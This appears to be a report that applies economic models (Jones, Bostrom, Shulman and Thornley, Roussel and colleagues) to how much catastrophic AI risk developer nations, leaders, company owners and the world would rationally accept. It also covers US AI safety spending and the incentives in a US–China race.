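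These studies give no values of γ to use in the calculation, but they do suggest which way its result should move. Suppose that everybody values a year of life at 6 years of their own consumption, so that income makes no difference, and that γ is 2 among Americans and 1 elsewhere. For a tenfold gain, Americans would accept a 13.0% risk and people abroad 27.7%. The developer nation would again be more cautious than the rest of the world would want.

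There are two reasons not to rely on this result. First, the questions were about money and adventure, and someone who likes lotteries may not want to gamble with their family's survival. Second, Falk and colleagues found more variation within countries than between them, so a country's choices may depend less on its average citizen than on which citizens decide.

In some circumstances, a nation can also accept more AI risk than would be best for the world. Suppose that a safe AI would protect people against other dangers, such as nuclear war, and that each year of waiting cuts the AI's own catastrophe risk by a tenth. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the safety gained in a year exceeds that year's danger from other causes. If humanity faces a 0.1% chance of extinction each year from other causes, it should wait until the AI's risk has fallen to about 1%. A nation that sees a 1% chance each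 year of its own destruction in a war should wait only until the risk is about 9%, because it is worried about a war that most of humanity would survive.

### Leaders and owners who gain more than citizens

The national limit describes what would be best for a developer nation's citizens on average, but the person who decides may have quite different interests. Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Political Bias and War*, studied this problem for decisions to go to war. They define political bias as a leader's ratio of risk to reward from a war, compared with the country's ratio. A leader who would keep much of what the country wins, but would not fight, has a reason to start wars that are bad for the people.

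The same idea applies to AI, because the limit depends only on the ratio of G to U, or what someone stands to gain relative to what they have to lose. If a leader's ratio is twice the average citizen's, the limit rises from 27.7% to 43.4% with γ at 1 and from 13.0% to 23.1% with γ at 2. If the leader's ratio is half the average citizen's, the limits fall to 16.1% and 7.0%. A president who would take the blame for an accident but get little credit for growth might have a ratio that low.

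Jackson and Morelli also prove that if neither country's leader is biased and the countries can commit to a peace treaty, some payment from one to the other will always prevent a war, but that no payment will if the bias is strong enough. By analogy, money from other countries might persuade a developer nation to slow down if its leaders wanted what its citizens wanted, but might fail if they wanted power or a place in history.

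Owners of AI companies are the other group whose gains may differ from those of citizens. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a sudden leap in AI that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the share that goes to ordinary households. Their consumption falls by 25%, and the owners of AI companies receive the rest of the total. Households can partly insure themselves by buying shares in listed AI companies, but they cannot buy the founders' stakes and private companies that gain the most. They may therefore reasonably want to block AI even when it would benefit society as a whole.

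Chen wrote the specification and a preface, and AI agents produced the rest of the paper. In the preface, Chen points out that the result about blocking AI holds only if the model leaves out the risk of extinction, which Chen had failed to ask the agents to include.

The two-country calculation can add the missing extinction risk. Suppose that owners are 5% of the developer nation's people and begin with 20% of its consumption. With Chen's figures, their consumption rises 4.5-fold while everyone else's falls by a quarter. If γ is 1, the owners would accept a 16.9% risk of extinction, but the other 95% would refuse the AI even if it carried no risk. A government that gave every citizen equal weight would also refuse it, because the average gain is negative. The national limit is therefore zero, and any risk that the owners persuade the government to accept is too high for both the nation and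 the world.

### Whether developers already bear the risk

In a May 2025 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, Matthew Barnett used Jones's model to argue that concern about the developers' incentives is misplaced. He reasoned that an AI that kills everyone would also kill its engineers and investors, so they cannot push the harm onto others as a factory can with its waste. Higher incomes and medical breakthroughs would also reach people everywhere, not only the company that got there first. In his view, each company's private calculation therefore already includes much of what matters to society.

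Barnett thinks companies that appear to be racing are mostly acting on different beliefs. One company expects larger benefits from growth, and another expects risk to rise faster as systems improve. He calls this a dispute about facts and forecasts, not a tragedy of the commons, in which everyone would prefer that all hold back but each gains by not doing so.

Gabriel Weil takes the opposite view in a commentary first published by Lawfare. He argues that developers do not bear the catastrophic risks their systems create, which makes those risks a classic negative externality and a reason to hold developers legally liable. His example is an AI system that helps terrorists build a bioweapon.

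Weil and Barnett disagree partly because they have different catastrophes in mind. Weil's argument is strong for a catastrophe such as a bioweapon attack, which might kill millions of people and leave the developer's staff unharmed, while the company can lose no more than it is worth. Barnett's argument concerns extinction, in which the developers die with everybody else. But their choice is the right one only if they also gain no more than other people do, as in the top row of the first table. The rows beneath it show how quickly the conclusion fails when the gains arrive late or stay within the leading nation. Barnett's conclusion therefore depends on his assumption that the gains will be widely shared.

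His argument about wealth is stronger. Someone who already consumes 100 times as much as an average American has a lot to lose. With γ at 1, this person would accept a 17.8% risk to become ten times richer, compared with 27.7% for the average citizen, and would have to become about 59 times richer to accept a 27.7% risk. With γ at 2, even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 0.14%. The desire to consume more therefore poorly explains why very rich founders would take large risks with everyone's lives.

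Other motives could explain it. A founder may want to be the person who builds the most important technology in history, or may think a rival would build it less safely. Neither motive appears in a utility function based on consumption. In the surveys, wealthier people within a country also tend to be more willing to take risks.

Even if Barnett is right that companies disagree only about facts, the outcome may be too risky. Suppose ten companies each have a limit of 27.7%, the same as the nation's, and their estimates of the actual risk range from 10% to 50%. If any one of them can build the system alone, the company with the lowest estimate will go ahead, although it has probably made the largest mistake. The government of a developer nation could prevent this by requiring the companies to pool their evidence and deciding for all of them. But it can't do the same for companies in another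 country, and the most optimistic of those could still go first.

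## Bostrom's model, where AI also lengthens lives

The two-country calculation left out longer lives, which may be AI's largest benefit. Bostrom (2026) models this benefit in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He concludes that people alive today should often accept a high risk of catastrophe, even though his 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped persuade many people that advanced AI could destroy humanity. His reason is that about 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could lengthen lives. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

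### The 97% cut-off

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. A superintelligence with the right goals could cure diseases and reverse ageing. If everyone then had the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, life expectancy would be roughly 1,400 years. Suppose that a launch carries a risk x of killing everybody at once. It raises life expectancy as long as

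(1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40,

so x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%. The figure depends on the length of the new lives. If AI added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

Bostrom's 97% figure means only that, if his assumptions hold, launching at any risk below 97% increases the average living person's expected remaining years of life. He later wrote on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, that calling such a risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading. The figure doesn't account for who gains or whether the thousandth year of life is worth as much as the fortieth. It also compares only launching now with never launching.

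### Waiting for a safer system

In Bostrom's next model, people can also launch later. Safety research cuts the catastrophe risk by a fixed percentage each year, but people who might have lived for centuries die during the wait. Let m₀ be today's death rate (1/40 a year), m₁ the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), r the rate at which the risk falls and ρ the discount rate. Launching is best once the risk has fallen to

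(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + ρ + r).

| Yearly cut in risk from safety research | Launch once risk falls to (no discounting) | Launch once risk falls to (3% discount rate) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 44.2% |
| 1% | 69.3% | 37.3% |
| 10% | 18.6% | 15.1% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

The 97% figure therefore holds only if waiting achieves nothing. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, people who don't discount the future should wait about eight months when the risk starts at 20%, and 9.4 years when it starts at 50%. They should wait longest when research makes steady but slow progress, because very fast progress soon makes the risk small, and very slow progress leaves little to gain by waiting.

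Discounting matters most when safety research achieves little. At 3% a year, 1,400 expected years of life are worth 32.6 years today and 40 are worth 18.2, so the gain from living longer looks much smaller.

Bostrom also adjusts for extra years being worth less as lives get longer, by raising discounted years of life to the power 0.74, a typical value in health economics. If life after the launch is twice as good, this lowers the cut-off at a 3% discount rate from 72% to 61%. The adjustment is probably too small, because it implies that people would accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining years, and Bostrom thinks few would accept a 50% chance.

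His more detailed models assume that safety research speeds up once a powerful system exists, because researchers can study the system and use it to help them. In one scenario, that system is five years away and research cuts the risk by 10% a year until then. The rate jumps to 70% a year for the first few months after the system arrives, and then slows in stages. The best pause after the system arrives is about four months if the risk today is 20%, and 16 months if it is 50%. If people could also choose how fast to build the system, they should launch 3.7 years earlier than planned at 20% risk and 11 months earlier at 50%. Bostrom's overall advice is to build the system quickly and then pause before deploying it.

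These waits are probably too short, because the model overestimates how many people die during them. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's people. His model uses 2.5%, or about 205 million deaths a year, because it gives everyone the same chance of dying whatever their age. With the real death rate in the formula, no discounting and risk falling 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 6%, instead of 18.6%.

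### Who should want an earlier launch

The best launch date differs from person to person. Bostrom argues that old and sick people should prefer an earlier one because they may not live through a long wait. So should people whose lives are poor or miserable, because they have less to lose and more to gain. At a 3% discount rate and with no safety progress, his formula gives a cut-off of 76% for someone with 10 years left to live and 34% for someone with 60. The forum post *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence* points out that old people dominate Western politics, which gives Western governments an extra reason to rush.

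Many theories of social welfare give extra weight to benefits for the worst off. Bostrom concludes that these theories favour shorter timelines, since the worst off should prefer an early launch. Poor countries have younger populations, and younger people can wait longer, but people in poor countries still have fewer years left on average. Life expectancy at birth in the richest countries can exceed that in the poorest by more than 25 years, and the age difference offsets only part of this.

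Bostrom also considers the view that a life is complete at about 70. That view would favour the young, who have the most to lose from a disaster, and so would support a later launch. He rejects it because old age seems unattractive mainly because of illness and frailty, which the new medicine would remove. In his account, concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since grandparents want to protect their grandchildren and grandchildren want to save their grandparents.

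All these arguments assume that everyone gets the medicine when the AI succeeds. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country might gain more than others, but says that question is outside the scope of his paper.

### If the medicine arrives 25 years late

The following illustration uses Bostrom's formulas and numbers but is not his. The nation that develops the AI gets the new medicine at once, and everyone else gets it after 25 years. A failed launch still kills everyone immediately. This report later covers how quickly medicines and AI have actually spread.

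Without discounting, the calculation for a person abroad is:

- The chance of surviving the 25-year lag is e^(−25/40), or 53.5%.
- Expected years of life during the lag are 40 × (1 − 0.535), or 18.6.
- Expected years after the lag are 0.535 × 1,400, or about 749.
- The total is 768 years, so the cut-off is 1 − 40/768, or 94.8%.

Almost half of the people abroad lose their chance of a long life because of the lag, but the cut-off barely changes, since 768 years is still far more than 40.

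With a 3% discount rate, a life without AI is worth 1/(0.025 + 0.03), or 18.18 years. A life with the medicine from the start is worth 32.56 years, which gives the developer nation's citizens a cut-off of 44.2%. For people abroad, deaths and discounting reduce the weight on life after the 25-year lag to e^(−0.055 × 25), or 0.253. Their lives are therefore worth 18.18 × (1 − 0.253) + 0.253 × 32.56, or 21.82 years, and their cut-off is 1 − 18.18/21.82, or 16.7%.

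The next table repeats this for the other discount rates that Bostrom uses. The last column is for a global planner, assuming 4% of the world's people live in the developer nation.

| Discount rate | National limit | Limit for people abroad | Global limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.1% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| 1.5% | 60.7% | 36.2% | 37.8% |
| 3% | 44.2% | 16.7% | 18.3% |
| 5% | 32.4% | 6.8% | 8.2% |

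A nation that discounts at 3% would accept more than twice as much risk as the planner would. If the risk starts at 50% and research cuts it by 10% a year, the nation's citizens should want to launch after 11 years, while people abroad should want to wait 21.

These results also depend on the assumption that the chance of death is the same at every age. If instead everyone lives to 80 and every age is equally common, people still have an average of 40 years left, but at a 3% discount rate the cut-offs are 36% in the developer nation and 20% abroad. The lag still cuts the acceptable risk by almost half.

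A lag also weakens Bostrom's argument that poor people should want an early launch. Suppose people in a poor country have 30 years left to live on average instead of 40. With no lag and a 3% discount rate, their cut-off is 51.5%, so they would accept more risk than the developer nation's citizens. A lag of about five years would remove that difference if quality of life improves equally everywhere.

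The undiscounted results that look reassuring about lags depend on simply adding up years of life, a way of counting that few people would endorse. If the medicine never left the developer nation, a planner who counted this way would still accept a 58% risk of killing everyone to give 4% of people 1,400 years each, while people abroad would reject any risk. With a 3% discount rate, the planner's limit falls to 3.1%.

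### From life expectancy to a public decision

Patients choose surgery for themselves, but a launch puts everybody at risk, including people who would refuse. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He thinks a launch should need the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that people want what the model assumes, and expects most would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but it fits the way people avoid much smaller risks.

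Bostrom says in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Haggstrom calls an earlier passage, which limits the analysis to people alive today, a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions. On LessWrong, the researcher Jan Kulveit predicted that people would quote the calculation as a general case for speeding up AI development. Bostrom agreed that this was plausible, and replied that an analysis can inform a choice without settling who should make it, and that a complete moral view might include the interests of living people as one part among several.

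In a footnote, Bostrom writes that the risk could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would be acceptable under the 97% rule. A commenter objected that almost everyone would find this horrifying, and that a 97% chance of extinction is even worse because it would probably leave nobody to rebuild. Bostrom answered that killing people at random may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes even when everyone faced the same odds. Both reasons come from outside the model, so the cut-off alone cannot show that a launch is justified.

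Readers also pointed to possibilities that the main models leave out. A small group might control the AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. This possibility would lower the limit far more for people outside the group than for those inside it. Medicine might also extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom models that case and finds that the best pause becomes longer. In one scenario where the risk starts at 50%, it rises from 16 months to just over six years. He doesn't estimate how likely such medical progress is, which one commenter considered a serious gap in an argument about saving lives.

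### Counting people not yet born

Bostrom takes a person-affecting perspective, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal perspective also counts people who might live in the future. Philosophers disagree about which to use. One long-standing objection to person-affecting views is the non-identity problem. According to *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, such views seem to permit creating a person with a barely good life instead of a different person with a wonderful one. A growing number of philosophers accept that conclusion, while others have developed versions of the view that avoid it.

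Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, compared the person-affecting approach to the reasoning of a sociopath who will risk any number of other lives to extend their own. He argued that governments care about future people, since they plan decades ahead for climate change and much longer for nuclear waste. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on current citizens, and that voters care relatively little even about people now living in other countries. If Bostrom is right about voters, a developer nation would probably act on its national limit unless something outside its politics restrained it.

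Counting future generations would lower both limits, because extinction would destroy their lives too. If there would be 100 future people for every person alive today, each living for 80 years, whether or not anyone launches AI now, that adds 8,000 years to both sides of Bostrom's rule. Without discounting, the national limit falls from 97.1% to 14.5% (1 − 8,040/9,400). With 1,000 future people for each living person, the limit is 1.7%.

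AI might also make future lives longer, which is why counting distant generations raised Jones's limit when AI halved the death rate. But his calculation compared having AI with never having it. If people can launch a safer AI later, most future generations will get the longer lives anyway. Waiting would then mainly harm people alive now, while extinction would prevent all later generations from existing. Bostrom's earlier work found that, on an impersonal view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

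A nation that counts only its own descendants would lower its limit for the same reason as the planner, and the same calculation applies if its population grows no faster than the world's. But the delay before medicine reaches other countries now matters even without discounting. With 100 future people for each living person and a 25-year delay, the global limit is 8.6%, compared with 14.5% for the developer nation.

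## American cost-benefit analysis that counts only American lives

Bostrom's launch dates and Jones's stopping rule both concern how much danger to accept, a decision in which population cancels out. Population does affect how much to spend on safety, so a nation that counts only its own people will spend less than a planner who counts everyone in the world, though it might still have good reason to spend a lot.

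### A 1% risk of death per decade

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies use for road safety and pollution rules to events that would kill at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next 100 years, which are 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is 17%, or about 1.85% per decade if it is constant. Such an event would kill at least five in nine people, and about 6% of Americans will die of something else first. So the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one of these catastrophes in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

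Ord's figures are judgements, and AI accounts for more than half of the total. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three, and they accept that the risk may be lower this decade than in later ones.

They then propose a package of measures that includes prototype vaccines, a network that looks for new pathogens in wastewater, steps to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and AI safety research. They put its cost at less than $400 billion over ten years and its effect at a cut of at least 0.1 percentage points in the risk of catastrophe. They have no model behind the second figure. They ask readers to imagine a large number of possible worlds like ours, and consider it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. The benefit to Americans is then:

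- A cut of 0.1 points in the risk of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million each, the lowest value of a statistical life in the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit comes only after ten years and the discount rate is 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

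The package easily passes the test, even with the cautious inputs Shulman and Thornley chose. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive, and their share alone, $517 billion, exceeds the cost. Shulman and Thornley consider a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points more likely. With that reduction, a central value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

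However, AI safety and governance make up at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in the detailed costing, and almost all the rest is for measures against pandemics. With the cautious inputs, spending $10 billion on AI would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one chance in 65,000. That is about a 700th of the AI risk that Ord's estimate implies for a decade. Nobody has measured whether safety research can achieve a reduction of that size.

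### Why they don't appeal to future generations

Longtermists, who care particularly about humanity's distant future, often argue for the same measures on the grounds that extinction would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument would also justify extreme sacrifices for tiny cuts in risk, such as paying scientists large salaries not to work on dangerous technologies, or cutting pensions and medical care to pay for permanent underground colonies. Voters would throw out a government that tried this, whereas the US government already uses cost-benefit analysis routinely.

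They also argue that counting only living people would sacrifice little safety. The measures that best protect people alive today are mostly the ones that best prevent extinction, and each extra measure achieves less than the one before. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that an outbreak of that size ends in catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1%. By itself, a measure that halves either chance cuts the overall risk by half a percentage point. If another measure has already halved the other chance, it cuts the risk by only a quarter of a point.

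The main exception is shelters where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, since these would save few people now alive. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments should fund them to the extent that citizens are willing to pay. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion a year.

If returns to safety spending fall this steeply, a nation that spent only what was best for itself would already have bought most of the available safety. Spending the amount that was best for the world would then cost much more but reduce the risk only a little further. The claim about returns is based on reasoning and a schematic graph, not data.

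### Jones's rule for safety spending

Jones asks the same question about AI alone. He points out that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. His figure of $100,000 per American for avoiding a 1% risk of death is only an upper limit, because safety spending may remove only part of the risk. In his model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for a period of about ten years, after which the catastrophe either happens or does not. They have the balance right when the last dollar spent on safety is worth as much to them as the last dollar consumed. That gives

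s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V,

where s is the share of income spent on safety, δ is the catastrophe risk and V is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. The remaining term, η (eta), is the percentage by which risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for V, which is $10 million divided by consumption of $56,000 a year. Multiplying these gives 1.8%, which he presents as a lower bound on the share of GDP worth spending.

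The full model adds diminishing returns. In the baseline, spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. Jones finds that people should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, cutting the risk to 0.67%. He then ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs, including risks between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of runs, and zero in 33% because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson (2026), who wrote up the work for Stanford, that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

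Most of these percentages look too high, apparently because the model mixes up years and ten-year periods. Spending on safety lasts a whole period, but lives are valued in years of consumption, which makes safety look about ten times as cost-effective as it is. In the baseline result, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. It would cut the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $100,000 a point. These results come from a March 2025 draft, and Jones's slides from August 2025 repeat them.

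Using the same units throughout lowers the bound from 1.8% to 0.18% of GDP a year for ten years, which is still about $56 billion annually. The best level of spending in the baseline falls from 15.8% of GDP to zero, and by a rough calculation more than four-fifths of the simulated runs would also give zero. But the result depends heavily on the size of the risk. With the other baseline inputs unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk passes about 2.4%. At 5%, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the best level is 8.3% of GDP.

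The bound stays above zero because it assumes that a 1% increase in spending always has the same proportional effect on risk, however little a country spends, which makes the first few dollars extremely effective. In the full model, the first dollars are only slightly more effective than later ones. Under that model's baseline, $400 billion would cut the risk by less than 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect a cut of 0.1 points from a $400 billion package, most of which would go on other dangers. The case for large national spending on AI safety therefore depends less on the value of life than on what the first few billion dollars would achieve. Shulman and Thornley's assumption seems closer to the truth for a field that has had so little money.

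### What one country's budget leaves out

A 0.1-percentage-point cut in the risk of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people saves 5 million lives in expectation, of which fewer than 4% are American. If the cut cost the United States $400 billion, that would be about $2.2 million per life saved for a government that counts only American lives, and $80,000 for a global planner who counts everyone.

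On Shulman and Thornley's cautious inputs, the United States should pay at most $646 billion for the cut. A planner who valued every life at the American figure would pay nearly $18 trillion, about 27 times as much. That overstates what the rest of the world would pay, because poorer people have less money to spend on safety. If everyone values their own life at the same multiple of their consumption, the world total is about six times the American one, or $3.8 trillion. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 points, which would be too expensive for the United States alone but well worth it for a group of countries that shared the bill.

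The same gap appears in Jones's formula for how spending reduces risk:

δ = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αNx).

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ (phi) is the share of it that money can remove, α (alpha) is the effectiveness of each dollar and N is the number of people who each pay x. Spending affects the risk only through its total, N times x. When Americans act alone, N is the number of Americans. If everyone in the world pays the same share of income as Americans would, the total is about six times as large. The table uses Jones's baseline values, with the units corrected.

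| Risk with no spending | Best US spending alone (share of GDP a year) | Risk left | Best spending if the world pays together | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 1% | 2.1% | 0.71% |
| 5% | 8.3% | 3.9% | 5.8% | 2.7% |

In the first row, Americans acting alone would be right to spend nothing, although the world should spend 2.1% of its income. The same pattern holds for any risk between about 0.4% and 2.4%. In the second row, each American pays less under the joint arrangement and ends up safer, so even selfish Americans should want other countries to join. Chevalier (2025), responding to Jones in *Existential AI risk*, warns that other countries may prefer to free-ride on American spending, and that if the United States slowed its AI development, poorer countries might take more risk to get the economic benefits sooner.

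Safety spending protects foreigners as well as Americans only if the results reach the companies that build dangerous systems. Blomquist and colleagues note that some safety research also makes AI more capable, so governments may keep it secret to protect their lead. A method that keeps an American system under control does nothing to control a Chinese one if Chinese engineers never see it. Americans would then be less protected too, since an AI built anywhere could kill them.

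### What the United States spends

The main federal office for AI safety is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In June, a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment. Congress had still not settled funding for fiscal 2027 by November. The current stopgap expires on December 11, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

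CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which received at least $55 million for AI research and measurement in fiscal 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ. Much of that work has little to do with catastrophes. By contrast, the government pledged $5 billion in July for using AI in scientific research (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Shulman and Thornley estimate that the world spends less than $100 million a year on reducing catastrophic risk from AI, but they base this on a 2020 figure that is probably out of date.

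CAISI's budget is about 3 cents per American, or about 1/5,600 of the $56 billion a year that Jones's corrected bound implies. That budget leaves out the safety research that companies pay for and government rules that reduce risk at little cost to the Treasury. Growiec and Prettner find a much wider gap. They calculate that a planner facing a 1% risk would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid it, but their model puts an implausibly high value on a year of life.

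At $10 million per American life, CAISI's $10 million budget is worth spending if it saves one American life in expectation, which requires cutting the risk of extinction by one chance in 342 million. A $100 million budget would need to save ten. Unless the work is almost useless, the United States is probably spending less than its own citizens' interests justify, even if it gives no weight to foreign lives.

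### Why a government might spend too little on its own people

Chevalier looks for an explanation in asteroid collisions, a danger that governments understand much better. The United States began serious work on deflecting asteroids in 2015, and in 2022 a NASA spacecraft successfully changed the path of a harmless one. Chevalier puts the total cost at $3 billion, which she considers generous, and guesses that the work halved a risk to the US population of about 2.4 in a million per year. Over ten years that saves about 4,000 American lives in expectation, at roughly $0.75 million each. Jones's method would justify paying about $7.5 million each, so the government could have justified spending far more. Chevalier notes that further spending might have achieved less per dollar, which would narrow the gap.

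Public opposition can't explain the low spending. In a 2023 Pew survey that Chevalier cites, only 9% of Americans thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence, and 60% thought it should be the agency's highest priority. Countries also gain no advantage over their rivals by neglecting asteroid defence. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and Chevalier finds that other countries spend almost nothing.

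One possible reason is that people think extinction is less bad than the sum of all the individual deaths. Another is that they find very small probabilities hard to judge. Chevalier thinks this is a greater problem for AI, because voters can't tell whether a government is spending enough when experts disagree so much about the risk. She noted in September 2025 that Congress and the president had kept up spending on asteroids in their 2026 budgets while cutting spending on AI risk.

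Shulman and Thornley put more weight on incentives inside the country. Almost everyone would benefit from a safer world, but few people gain by working for it, because they bear much of the burden and receive a tiny share of the benefit. Politicians have little reason to take up a cause that few voters have heard of. Safety is therefore a public good among Americans as well as among nations, and both individuals and nations free-ride on the efforts of others.

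Short political horizons make this worse, but they can't explain a budget of $10 million. If the risk is spread evenly over ten years, a president who cared only about deaths during a four-year term would still count 40% of it. To justify its budget, CAISI would then have to save two or three lives over the decade instead of one.

Disbelief in the risk is a stronger explanation, but the disbelief would have to be extreme. Someone who put the chance of extinction in the next decade at one in a million would still expect about 342 American deaths. At $10 million each, these are worth $3.4 billion, so a $10 million programme would only have to remove 0.3% of the risk to justify its cost.

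Doubt about whether spending works is harder to dismiss, and it can justify any budget, including zero. When Obernolte withdrew his amendment, he said it was not yet possible to know exactly how much money CAISI needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the cap on how many technical experts it could hire, because the right number wasn't clear either. This uncertainty is a reason to start with modest sums and see what they achieve, but it doesn't explain why the sums are this small. A government may also hold back because it fears that caution would let a rival take the lead.

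## The United States and China as rivals

The limits so far assume that a developer nation can prevent a catastrophe by refusing to build the AI. If a rival is working on the same technology, refusing may only change which country builds it. That makes a national government willing to accept much more risk.

### How a rival raises the national limit

Take the earlier example in which AI raises citizens' consumption tenfold and γ is 2. With no rival, the national limit is 13.0%. Now suppose that a rival will build the system if the nation holds back, that the rival's system has a 30% chance of killing everyone, and that the winner keeps all the gains. If the nation holds back, its citizens have a 70% chance of going on living as they do now, with a utility of 6. If it goes first, survivors have a utility of 6.9. Going first is worthwhile as long as

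(1 − δ) × 6.9 is greater than 0.7 × 6,

so the national limit rises to 39%. The nation would accept a system nine points more dangerous than its rival's in order to be the winner. If the gains reached both countries at once whoever won, the right-hand side would be 0.7 × 6.9 and the limit would be 30%. The nation should then go first only if its own system is the safer one, which is also what a global planner would want.

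The rival can make the same calculation. Going first usually means less testing, so this example assumes that either country can get ahead by taking more risk. A rival that expects the first nation to launch at a 39% risk of catastrophe would accept up to 47% to launch sooner, and the first nation would then accept 54%. Nothing in the calculation limits how high the risk can go, so this continues until one side cannot move any faster.

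Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published the first formal model of this kind of race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, competitors gain speed by skimping on safety. According to Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the model implies that competitive pressure and knowing too much about a rival's progress both make a disaster more likely.

### When both countries should want a moratorium

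Roussel and colleagues argue that racing is not always in a country's interest, even with a rival. In their model, two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause and take every precaution. Four quantities determine the result:

- The capability gap is how far the frontrunner leads the laggard. A wider gap gives the frontrunner a better chance of winning.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
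- The cost of losing control, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be for each state, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty is how unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence. More uncertainty makes a lead count for less.

In the model, a state that wins after pausing has a safe system, while one that wins after racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe that harms both states. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster. Those researchers were judging AI in general, so their answers don't support the model's assumption that a pause would remove the danger.

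Suppose that the two countries are equally capable, the winner's advantage is 1 and uncertainty is low. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. A country that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning to 82%, and its expected payoff is

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C).

This falls below 0.5 once C exceeds about 1.6, and above that value neither country gains by breaking a mutual pause. Pausing while the rival races makes sense only if C is above about 8.9, because the country that pauses has only an 18% chance of winning and still faces most of the danger.

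The model has four possible outcomes, the first of which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. If C is below 1.6, both countries race, although both would be better off if neither did. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, the outcome is Trust, where each country wants to pause if it is confident that the other will, and to race if it is not. If C is above 8.9, the outcome is Safe Harmony, where both pause without needing reassurance.

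The fourth, Subversion, requires a clear leader. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both countries made the same choice. It should pause whatever the laggard does once C passes about 1.4. But the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing against a cautious leader, and it should race until C reaches about 3.6.

Roussel and colleagues don't estimate C, but the utility scale used earlier gives a rough figure. For a government that counts only its own citizens, C is the utility they would still have after losing the race, divided by the extra utility they would get from winning. If losers keep their present consumption and winners get ten times as much, C is 2.6 when γ is 1 and 6.7 when γ is 2. The table applies the formulas to two equal rivals.

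| Risk when racing | Uncertainty | Mutual pause holds if C is above | Pause whatever the rival does if C is above | Outcome with γ = 1 | Outcome with γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Low | 1.6 | 8.9 | Trust | Trust |
| 15% | Moderate | 0.8 | 2.2 | Both pause | Both pause |
| 5% | Low | 2.9 | 5.2 | Both race | Both pause |

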